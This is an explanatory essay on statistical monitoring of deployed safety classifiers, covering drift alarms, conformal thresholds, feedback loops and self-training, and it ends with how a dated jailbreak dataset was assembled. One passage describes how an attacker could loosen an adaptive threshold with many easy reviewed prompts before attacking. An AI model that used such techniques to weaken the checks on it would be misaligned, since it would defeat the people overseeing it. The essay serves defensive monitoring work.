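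Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it compares the judge with human reviewers on the traffic under study. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that with a yes-or-no judge, the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size if the human-labelled sample comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of the method with separate human labels for each model remained reliable where sharing error rates across models failed. A company using it must pay for new human labels for every new version of its language model.

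## The theory of drift alarms and moving thresholds

A company that audits its classifier every week will get some error estimates that look bad only by chance. To avoid retraining after every unlucky sample, it can use a *drift alarm*, a statistical test on the incoming stream that signals a change from a reference period. It can also adjust the classifier's threshold automatically as reviewers find errors. Each method has a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread.

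### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the company tests every week at the 5% level whether the error rate has risen. Each week without change then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent weeks without drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing will probably start to ignore them.

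Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on pipelines in which language models grade other models' outputs, examined a test that compares a rolling window of recent results with a baseline after every observation. At the 5% significance level, the test raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. On streams with drift, some alarms came before the drift began.

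The obvious correction is to divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among the tests. With 52 tests, each gets about 0.1%, so an alarm requires an error estimate about 3.1 standard errors above the baseline, instead of 1.6. The company must also decide in advance how many tests it will run, or give later tests ever smaller shares. The correction is stricter than necessary when each test reuses the data from earlier ones, because the results then tend to agree and the total risk of a false alarm is below 5%.

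### Betting that something has changed

A better remedy is to accumulate evidence in a form that stays valid however often the company checks it. Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each audit label arrives, that the classifier made a mistake. Write *μ₀* for the error rate in the reference period, *X(t)* for the result of label *t* (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise), and *λ(t)* for the size of the bet. The bettor's wealth follows the rule

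*W(t) = W(t−1) · [1 + λ(t) · (X(t) − μ₀)]*

If *μ₀* is 2% and *λ* is 1.5, a mistake multiplies the wealth by 2.47 and a correct output multiplies it by 0.97. While the error rate stays at 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.47 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 1, so the bettor has no expected gain. Statisticians call a process with this property a *martingale*. The bettor can use earlier labels to choose each bet, but must fix it before the next label arrives and never risk more than the current wealth.

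*Ville's inequality* (1939) limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To see why for α = 5%, suppose a bettor starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. Fair bets cannot raise the average, so final wealth still averages at most 1. If more than 5% of bettors reached 20, their money alone would push the average above 1. The company therefore raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 in this example. It can check after every label for years, and the total probability of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

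If the error rate rises to 5% at the start, this bet triggers the alarm after roughly 200 labels. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. At 3%, the same bet tends to lose money, and even the best fixed bet for that rate would need roughly 1,400 labels. Practical tests therefore split their wealth across bets of several sizes.

The bettor also tends to lose money while the error rate is unchanged. After 1,000 labels at the old rate, the wealth is typically below 1/100,000, and an increase to 5% would then take over 900 labels to detect. The company can avoid this by starting a new test at every label and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. The guarantee is then that the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least 1/α. With a threshold of 20, that could mean a false alarm every 20 labels on average. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets the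 average at 20,000 for a related procedure. With a threshold of 20,000, detecting the increase from 2% to 5% takes roughly 600 labels.

The guarantee also requires the true reference error rate, which the company can only estimate. If the true rate was always 2.5% but the company uses 2%, the bets favour the bettor, and a well-chosen series of them will eventually trigger an alarm even though the error rate hasn't changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes this limitation of his own betting test, which uses the average of 500 earlier scores as its reference value. He also notes that a sliding-window test has no guarantee over the whole monitoring period, since each window's guarantee covers only that window.

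A similar problem affects E-valuator, a betting test that monitors a single run of a language model. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a second model scores the run after every step. The test's wealth is the probability of the scores so far among unsuccessful runs, divided by their probability among successful ones. Developers have to estimate these probabilities from past runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs. If the past runs are out of date, even this weaker guarantee no longer applies.

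### Change and harmful change

A test on inputs or scores needs no labels, so it can cover all traffic. But any large enough change will trigger it, whether or not the classifier has become less accurate. For example, the surge in conversations about tax before the American filing deadline could easily trigger a test on topics, even if the classifier made no mistakes on tax questions.

A test can also miss a change that matters. A test on the share of flagged prompts would not have raised an alarm after the new jailbreak in the earlier example, because the number of flags barely changed.

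Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly. The company first chooses a tolerance *ε*, the largest increase in risk that it is prepared to ignore. From old labelled data, it calculates an upper bound *U* on the classifier's old risk. As new labels arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound *L(t)* on the average risk since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

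*L(t) > U + ε*

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Betting is one way to construct it. If *U* has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and *L(t)* has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The company doesn't need to know the old risk exactly, because *U* allows for uncertainty about it.

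The procedure makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it requires a bounded loss, independent observations and true labels for at least some new items. The labels can arrive late, and an audit sample can supply them. Independence is harder to satisfy with attackers, who may keep rewording a prompt until one version gets through.

An experiment by Podkopaev and Ramdas shows how hard it is to guess which changes are harmful. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, moved or covered with a zigzag line. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance, even though to a person it looks like the mildest change.

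Because *L(t)* concerns the average risk since monitoring began, a long period of low risk can delay the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 2% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 10%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average passes 7% only after about 16,700 more labels, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Starting new tests regularly avoids the delay but gives the weaker guarantee about false alarms.

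Labeling remains the main expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by combining a few with synthetic labels, much as prediction-powered inference does for a single estimate.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no new labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model on old labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each item. They then choose a cut-off so that most items with a predicted error above it actually have large errors. After release, they track the share of items above the cut-off, subtract the share that were false positives in the old data, and raise an alarm if a lower bound on the result exceeds the old level by more than the tolerance.

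The error predictor only needs to be accurate enough to rank most large errors above most small ones. The false-alarm guarantee requires that items with high predicted errors and low true errors make up no larger a share of traffic than they did in the old data. This condition held in about half of the experiments. Where it failed, the excess was often below 0.01, which Amoukou and colleagues consider very small. For the moderation classifier in the earlier example, though, an excess of 0.01 would mean one extra false positive from the error predictor per 100 prompts, which is nearly double the classifier's whole error rate of 545 mistakes per 100,000 prompts.

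In a test on American census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. These results are good for a method that uses no new labels, but its guarantee covers only false alarms, not detection. An error predictor can be wrong about new jailbreaks, just as a confidence-based estimate can, and the method would then raise no alarm.

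### Conformal prediction and its weighted form

A company can adjust how cautiously it uses the scores without waiting for an alarm. *Conformal prediction* turns a score into a set of plausible labels. Suppose a classifier scores each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The "strangeness" of the label "harmful" is 1 minus the score, and the strangeness of "harmless" is the score. The company calculates the strangeness of the correct label for 1,000 old prompts and takes the 901st smallest value, say 0.2, as its threshold. For a new prompt, the set contains every label with a strangeness of at most 0.2. A score of 0.05 gives "harmless", a score of 0.95 gives "harmful", and a score of 0.5 gives an empty set, so the company sends that prompt to a reviewer. The set contains the correct label with probability at least 90% if the old and new prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in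 which they could have arrived is equally likely.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and so can a change to the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on fixed tasks while varying the numerical precision of their weights and their *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are. Testing only with the settings used for calibration substantially overstated how reliable the prediction sets were under other settings. A developer who compresses a model to save money may therefore have to recalibrate even if the model's users haven't changed.

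Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) address covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by giving each old example an importance weight before setting the threshold. This restores the 90% guarantee if the rule for labelling prompts hasn't changed and the weights are correct or very nearly correct.

The weights are hard to estimate for text. Leong found that for three of the four safety classifiers he studied, the model that estimated the weights could tell old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old prompt the minimum weight, and the reweighting had no effect, with no sign that it had failed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) is one of several recent attempts to adapt conformal prediction to language models whose inputs come from a new domain.

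### A threshold that moves after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating weights. They let the miss rate used to set the threshold vary over time. Here a "miss" is any prompt whose set leaves out the correct label. Write *α* for the target miss rate, *α(t)* for the value in use at step *t*, and *err(t)* for the outcome, 1 for a miss and 0 for a success. After each label arrives,

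*α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))*

where *γ* is the step size. With *α* = 0.10 and *γ* = 0.01, a miss lowers *α(t)* by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. A lower *α(t)* gives a higher strangeness threshold and therefore larger sets. One miss cancels nine successes, so *α(t)* stays level only if one prompt in ten is a miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After *T* steps,

*α(T+1) = α(1) + γT · (α − average error)*

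and therefore

*average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)*

The left-hand side can be large only if *α(t)* has moved a long way, which the rule prevents. Once *α(t)* falls below 0, the set contains every possible label, so a miss is impossible and the next step must be upwards. Once it rises above 1, the set is empty, so every step is a miss and the next step must be downwards. As no step is longer than *γ*, *α(t)* always lies between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. This gives

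*|average error − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)*

With *α(1)* = 0.10, the bound after 10,000 steps is (0.90 + 0.01) / (0.01 × 10,000) = 0.0091, so the average miss rate must lie between 9.09% and 10.91%. After 1,000 steps the bound is 0.091, which allows an average from about 1% to 19%. After 100 steps it is 0.91, which is too loose to be useful.

A larger *γ* tightens the bound and speeds up the response to a shift, but makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès set *γ* to 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed *α* failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's share price, while the adaptive version kept coverage close to the 90% target.

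### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

The derivation uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of prompts, including one an attacker chose. But the bound covers only how often misses occur. A useless procedure that ignored the prompts and returned both labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have an average miss rate of 10%.

The update needs the correct label for each prompt before the next step. With 2,000 audit labels a week, 10,000 steps take five weeks, during which traffic may change several times. The guarantee also covers only the labelled prompts, so if reviewers label only prompts the classifier was unsure about, the threshold doesn't respond to confident mistakes.

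Even when every prompt is labeled without delay, an average miss rate can hide a group that bears most of the errors. Suppose new users send a tenth of all prompts and have a miss rate of 55%, while everyone else has a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, exactly on target. The problem is more serious when harm is rare, because if 1% of prompts are harmful, the prediction sets could leave out the correct label for every one of them and still have an overall miss rate well below 10%.

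Errors can also cluster in time. If a run of easy prompts produces 400 successes in a row, *α(t)* climbs from 0.10 to 0.50 and the sets shrink. Up to 56 misses in a row could then follow before *α(t)* falls below 0 and makes another miss impossible. An attacker who could send many easy prompts that get reviewed might loosen the threshold this way before starting the real attack.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference as weaker than the standard method's. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a partial fix for groups, using prediction sets that keep their coverage under every covariate shift in a class the user chooses. That class can include a shift towards each of several named groups. The company must still decide which groups to name, and a group that first appears after release won't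 be in the old data. For the online setting, *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) examines what weights that account for drift add to a related method for controlling the errors of large general-purpose models.

### Adapting first and raising an alarm only if that fails

Conformal prediction can also supply the bets for a drift alarm. For each new labelled item, the company calculates a *conformal p-value*, essentially the share of items so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who bets on low values can expect to make money only if new items have become stranger. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth a *conformal test martingale*.

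In its standard form, this test checks for any departure from exchangeability. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a slow change that left accuracy almost intact and one that badly damaged it, and the test behaved similarly in both cases. They also warn that the wealth can eventually start to fall, because the shifted data gradually become the norm.

Prinster and colleagues try to separate adaptable changes from harmful ones. Their system, WATCH, runs one test on the inputs alone and another on the inputs with their labels. When the input test detects a change, WATCH starts to estimate importance weights and uses them in the main test. The main test raises an alarm only if the labelled data still look strange after reweighting. The combination of results suggests a cause:

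| Input test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have corrected |
| Change detected | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

The last row would apply when a company changes its content rules but its users behave as before. The diagnosis is less reliable if new users arrive in the same week as new rules, because both tests would then trigger and the result would look like extreme covariate shift.

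In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in a way that did not push coverage below its 90% target. The standard conformal test still raised an alarm, while the weighted test adapted to the change and did not. They also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on harmful concept shifts in three datasets, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. On average, WATCH needed about 116 to 190 observations to detect the shift, and the older test needed about 537 to 803. None of the three datasets contained text, for which Leong found the weights hard to estimate.

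The theory behind WATCH has needed one correction. Early versions omitted a condition called *bag sufficiency*, under which new data may depend on which items came before but not on their order. Without it, successive p-values need not be independent, and the proof that false alarms are rare fails. The condition holds for the independent data that WATCH assumes, so the omission does not affect the experimental results. It may not hold when attackers base each new attempt on whether the last one got through. The main test also needs a correct label for every item it uses, so a company with 2,000 audit labels a week would wait several hours for 100 new observations even if reviewers worked around the clock.

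## The theory of estimators that shape their own training data

A drift alarm can show that a classifier needs updating, but the company often has to update it with data the classifier has already influenced. The classifier determines which requests go through, users change their behaviour in response, and some companies use the classifier to label its own training examples. Repeated updates can then preserve old errors or add new ones, even if each update looks reasonable.

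### Blocked requests leave no outcome

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A judge can find out whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing them. The known outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample. A chatbot's logs have a similar gap, because nobody sees what would have followed a blocked request.

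Suppose a company retrains its classifier every week on old labels and the outcomes of requests that went through. The classifier blocks any kind of request it estimates is more than 50% likely to be harmful. For requests to write exploit code, which takes advantage of security flaws, the company has 100 old labels, 60 of them "harmful". Professional security testers now send 1,000 such requests a week, and only 2% are harmful. The classifier blocks them all, so the company gets no new outcomes for this kind of request and the estimate stays at 60% indefinitely.

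Outcome data would correct the opposite mistake. If the classifier estimated 2% when the true figure was 60%, it would let the requests through, and about 600 harmful outcomes would appear in the first week. Outcome data therefore reveal when a classifier is too lenient but not when it is too strict. If the company counted each request blocked by the overly strict classifier as confirmed harm, 1,060 of its 1,100 labels would be "harmful" after one week, and the estimate would rise to 96%.

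Moderation models make mistakes that fall on particular groups. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines three slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The moderation model LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of them at high rates. A service that blocked these messages and learned only from the rest would never collect evidence that blocking them was a mistake.

Randomised review fixes this. If reviewers label a random 5% of blocked requests, they see 50 exploit-code requests a week and find about one harmful. Adding these to the old labels gives 61 harmful out of 150, or 41%, so the classifier stops blocking such requests. Weighting each new label by 20, because it represents 20 blocked requests, lowers the estimate to 7%.

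Bail data already contain some variation of this kind because judges differ. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on cases where human decision-makers disagree. A classifier with a fixed threshold treats identical requests identically, so the company has to introduce the variation itself. If it can learn the outcome only by letting a request through, releasing the 50 exploit-code requests would let through about one harmful request each week. IBM Research (2021) proposes weighing such harm against the value of better decisions later.

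The missing outcomes also limit what a company can learn from its logs about a replacement classifier. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When a proposed system was stricter than the loan officers, he could check its refusals against repayment records. When it was more lenient, there were no records for the extra borrowers. He explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which in the simplest case gives the width of the range within which the difference in risk between the two systems must lie:

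*width = (1 + ℓ) · Pr(old system refuses and new system accepts)*

Here *ℓ* is the loss from a wrong refusal divided by the loss from a wrong acceptance. Suppose the old classifier blocks 1,445 of every 100,000 prompts, and a new one would release 480 of those but otherwise agree with it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the new classifier could make anywhere from 480 fewer mistakes to 480 more. The old classifier makes only 545 mistakes in total, so the logs are almost no help in choosing between them.

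A chatbot company is in a better position than a judge because it still has the text of a blocked prompt, which a reviewer can read, and it can have the model write a reply without sending it. This recovers the label unless the label depends on the user's intent or on how the conversation would have continued. Retraining on labels from reviewers who read only flagged prompts has the opposite bias. Such retraining corrects false alarms but not misses, so the classifier tends to become too lenient. An audit sample of all traffic, both blocked and passed, avoids both biases.

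### Users who respond to the classifier

Blocking a request can also change what people send next. A toxicologist may reword a harmless question, and an attacker may switch to another jailbreak. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

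Write *θ* for the classifier's parameters and *D(θ)* for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using it. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on that distribution:

*PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ℓ(θ; x, y)]*

Ordinary retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the traffic that the current classifier has produced. A classifier is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same classifier. It is *performatively optimal* if no other classifier has a lower performative risk.

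Retraining may never reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example that could describe attackers. Suppose a company predicts the probability of an attack and retrains its estimator every week. If the prediction is at least ½, the company is on its guard and nobody attacks. If the prediction is lower, an attack is certain. After a quiet week, retraining lowers the prediction to 0, and the attackers return. The next retraining raises it to 1, and they leave. The squared error is 1 every week, whereas a constant prediction of ½ would have an error of ¼.

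The trouble in this example is that a tiny change in the prediction, from just below ½ to ½, reverses everyone's behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues exclude such jumps by requiring the distribution to be *ε-sensitive*:

*W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖*

The left-hand side is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small *ε* means that similar classifiers produce similar traffic.

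Convergence also depends on the loss. It must be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward in the parameters with curvature of at least *γ*, and *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most *β* as the parameters or the data change. If *ε < γ/β*, repeated retraining converges to a single stable classifier, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most *εβ/γ*. If that ratio is 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge without any one of these three conditions. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their records to look safer, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

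Even a stable classifier may not be the best one. In another of their examples, a feature *x* is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts an event with probability *½ + θx*. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling, so the true probability is *½ + (μ + εθ)x*. Retraining matches the current probability, which moves *θ* to *μ + εθ*, and it stops changing at *θ = μ/(1 − ε)*. The performative risk under squared error is

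*PR(θ) = ¼ − 2(μ + εθ)θ + θ²*

and its minimum is at *θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)*. If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% when *x* is 1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model is miscalibrated, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions have made the outcome less uncertain.

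Under strong convexity, the distance between a stable classifier and an optimal one is at most *2Lε/γ*, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, so the two are close if users respond weakly. In general, a stable classifier can be as bad as possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration on the data it produces and still have the highest performative risk. A company that checks calibration on current traffic could therefore miss a much better classifier that would have produced different traffic.

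A classifier could lower its performative risk while making the service worse. If it drove away every toxicologist, for example, it would no longer make mistakes on their prompts, so its average loss might fall.

The convexity condition makes this theory hard to apply to language-model services, because most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by assuming that traffic responds to the classifier's predictions, regardless of the parameters that produced them. This lets them require strong convexity only in the predictions, which common losses such as squared error satisfy. Under these and some further conditions, retraining converges to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier. One process that meets their conditions resembles social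 media moderation, where users whose posts are rejected change some easily altered features and try again.

But Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter measure of how much the traffic changes, which is finite only if the same inputs are possible under every classifier and only their frequencies differ. This condition fits users who reword a request in familiar ways, but not an attacker who responds to a new classifier by inventing a kind of jailbreak that never occurred before. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will stabilize against such attackers.

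Users and attackers also remember earlier classifiers, but the basic theory assumes that traffic depends only on the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which retraining still converges if the response to the classifier is mild enough. The survey also compares releasing each small update immediately with collecting more data before each release. Frequent releases work well when users respond weakly, but less frequent releases converge faster when users respond strongly. A company whose attackers react to every update may therefore do better with fewer, larger updates, although known jailbreaks would keep working for longer.

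Thresholds and alarms face the same feedback. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recalibrated repeatedly, proved that risk stays within its limit throughout, and tested the method on credit default predictions. Before monitoring, the company must decide what to measure. If hospital staff give extra care to patients with high risk scores, fewer of those patients are readmitted, and an accurate algorithm can appear to overestimate risk. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared six monitoring procedures for predicting hospital readmissions. They found that the choice of criterion affects how quickly a procedure detects a problem and what assumptions it requires.

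### Training on the classifier's own labels

Human labels are expensive, so a company may have the classifier label new traffic and then retrain it on those labels. This method, called *self-training*, can work if traffic changes slowly, even though it seems circular.

Suppose a single number describes each prompt, with harmless prompts at 0, harmful ones at 4, and the classifier's boundary at 2. Every month both groups move up by 1.5. After one month they are at 1.5 and 5.5, so the old boundary still labels every prompt correctly. Retraining on these labels puts the new boundary halfway between the groups, at 3.5. After another month the groups are at 3 and 7, and the new boundary is still correct. Without the first update, the old boundary at 2 would now label all prompts as harmful, and self-training on those labels would teach the classifier to flag everything.

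Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, generalise this argument. They study linear classifiers whose weights have a total size of at most *R*, which corresponds to a *margin* of *1/R* between the boundary and the nearest examples. Their main result assumes that:

- at every step, some classifier of this kind separates nearly all harmful from harmless items with that margin
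- between steps, items within each class move by at most *ρ*, which is smaller than *1/R*
- the share of harmful items stays the same.

In the example, the margin is 2 and the step is 1.5. Self-training makes no errors at any step if the classes are perfectly separable, the first classifier is perfect, and unlabelled data is unlimited.

A classifier that starts with some errors may pass them on. With *n* unlabelled items at each step, Kumar and colleagues prove that with high probability

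*new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] · old loss + α\* + a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n*

where *α\** is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data. The loss counts mistakes in full and correct answers near the boundary in part. If items move by half the margin, *ρR* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 4. Ignoring the other terms, the bound rises from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64% in three steps. Making the steps smaller helps, but the multiplier never falls below 2.

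This growth can occur under the proof's assumptions. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts that satisfies them and in which a starting loss of 1% rises to at least 32% after 12 steps and at least 50% after 14, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Self-training can also do damage when traffic hasn't changed. The loss then grows at most linearly, so 12 rounds could raise it from 1% to no more than 13%, whereas leaving the classifier alone would keep it at 1%.

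Errors don't accumulate under stronger assumptions. Kumar and colleagues prove that a version of self-training recovers the best classifier at every step if each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, the classes stay far enough apart, and the first classifier is close to the best one. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) analyzes the same step-by-step procedure further.

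The company has to limit the size of the classifier's weights during training. The classifier already predicts the labels it has just assigned, so without a limit it can reduce its loss by becoming more confident without moving its boundary. The company also has to train on definite labels rather than the classifier's own probabilities, because the existing parameters already fit those probabilities perfectly.

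Kumar and colleagues tested the method on American school portraits. They trained a classifier to identify gender in photographs from 1905 to 1935, then adapted it to photographs from 1969 to 1973. They also tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees.

| Accuracy on the final data | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 77% | 33% |
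| Self-training on all new data at once | 79% | 38% |
| Self-training step by step | 84% | 88% |

An entirely new kind of jailbreak may appear and take up a growing share of traffic, rather than old jailbreaks slowly turning into new ones. Kumar and colleagues tested a comparable case by mixing in a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with no intermediate angles. Step-by-step self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, and going straight to the final data reached 33.0%. The overall mix changed only slightly at each step, but each new image was very different from the old ones. A sudden viral jailbreak would also violate the assumption that the share of harmful items is constant.

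This objection is decisive for jailbreaks that resemble nothing in the old data. If the classifier confidently labels them harmless, self-training adds them to the training set with the wrong label, and an attacker could exploit this to corrupt the data. But many jailbreaks are edited copies of earlier ones, and self-training may keep up with a series of small edits. Only dated records such as those of Piet and colleagues can show how often real jailbreaks change in steps small enough for self-training to follow. Audit labels can also limit the damage, because they reveal growing errors that don't show up in the classifier's own labels.

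### Many small losses

A company can check each update against human labels before releasing it and still end up with a much worse classifier. Suppose it accepts any new version whose catch rate for harmful prompts is at most one percentage point below the current version's, perhaps because the new version is cheaper or raises fewer false alarms. If the first version catches 95% of harmful prompts, ten updates in a row that each lose one point will all pass, and the last version will catch 85%. It will miss 150 of every 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 50.

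Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can occur when each drug trial in a series shows that a new drug is "not much worse" than the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem for diagnostic software, which a manufacturer can change far more easily than a drug. It measures *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the software detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if neither measure is more than 5 percentage points worse and at least one is better.

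In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The first version scored about 79% on each measure. A policy that compared each proposal with the latest approved version ended at about 72% on both, after approving around ten versions on average.

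Comparing every proposal with the first version limits the total loss but doesn't protect later improvements. If updates raise sensitivity from 70% to 80%, the next one could lower it back to 70% and still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore compare each proposal with every version approved so far. In a simulation where proposals alternately improved and deteriorated, this policy ended at about 80% on both measures, while comparing only with the first version ended at about 75%. In the simulation of steady deterioration, comparing with every approved version kept both measures at about 78%.

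They also limit the risk of approving a bad version by chance. Like the risk of a false drift alarm, this risk grows with repeated tests. Their policy sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example 0.2 in any 15 periods. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If 15 tests share the budget equally, each runs at a level of about 1.3%.

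Stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, the policy with a budget averaged about 75% sensitivity over the whole simulation. The policy that compared proposals only with the latest version averaged 77%, and the policy that approved everything averaged 79%. For a moderation classifier, the delay would leave users exposed to jailbreaks that the version awaiting approval could detect.

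The guarantee was designed for a population that stays the same, but a language-model service's population changes. Feng and colleagues simulated proposed updates that were worse on average but temporarily looked better because conditions kept changing. Their policy approved some of these and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first version. Averaged over the whole simulation, the policy did worse than making no updates by only about 2 points.

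A company can reduce this problem by keeping its old classifiers and running them all on the current audit sample. Each new version is then compared with a fixed set of classifiers on today's traffic, so a change in traffic affects old and new versions alike. But if all the old versions are out of date, a new version could beat them and still perform badly, so the company should also set maximum miss and false positive rates for every new version. To run old probes, the company would also have to keep the language model whose activations they take as input.

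No automatic policy that Feng and colleagues studied can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. That interval would be too long for a service like ChatGPT, whose models change several times a year.

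## Time-stamped records of decay and retraining

A company needs to know how quickly its classifier gets worse to decide how often to retrain it. Researchers measure this by training a classifier on all the data from before a certain date and testing it on later data.

Many published accuracy figures come from a random split, where researchers shuffle all the examples and hold some back for testing. The classifier then trains on examples from the same weeks as the test examples, so the figures overstate its accuracy on later text. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found that the language models it tested generally scored lower on chronological splits than on random ones, with a larger gap in datasets that covered longer periods.

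A chronological test can also mislead, because later examples may be harder for any classifier. To account for this, *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, compared a classifier trained on older comments with one trained on comments from the same period as the test. It scored both by *F1*, which combines precision and the share of harmful items caught into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. The classifier trained on older comments scored 0.590 and the other 0.632, and the gap grew as the older data aged. The classifier trained on same-period comments also got worse over time, so the measure of staleness is the gap between the two scores rather than the older classifier's whole decline.

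### How JailbreaksOverTime was assembled

Piet and colleagues needed dated examples of both jailbreaks and ordinary requests. No single public source had good examples of both, so they combined three.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks in 2023 and others voted on whether they worked. The Internet Archive saved 188 copies of the site's data between 26 February and 27 December. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 reusable exploits from these copies and estimated how many votes each had on any given day.

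The site recorded votes but not uses, so the researchers simulated usage. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from a simulated novice or a simulated experienced user. Novices picked an exploit with probability proportional to its total votes, and experienced users picked one according to how quickly it was gaining votes. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks.

About 900 more came from JailbreakHub, an earlier collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too poor to use unchanged, and many of its "jailbreaks" were long role-playing stories that worked for only one purpose. Piet and colleagues therefore filtered the 2,674 distinct prompts they started with. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising common requests.

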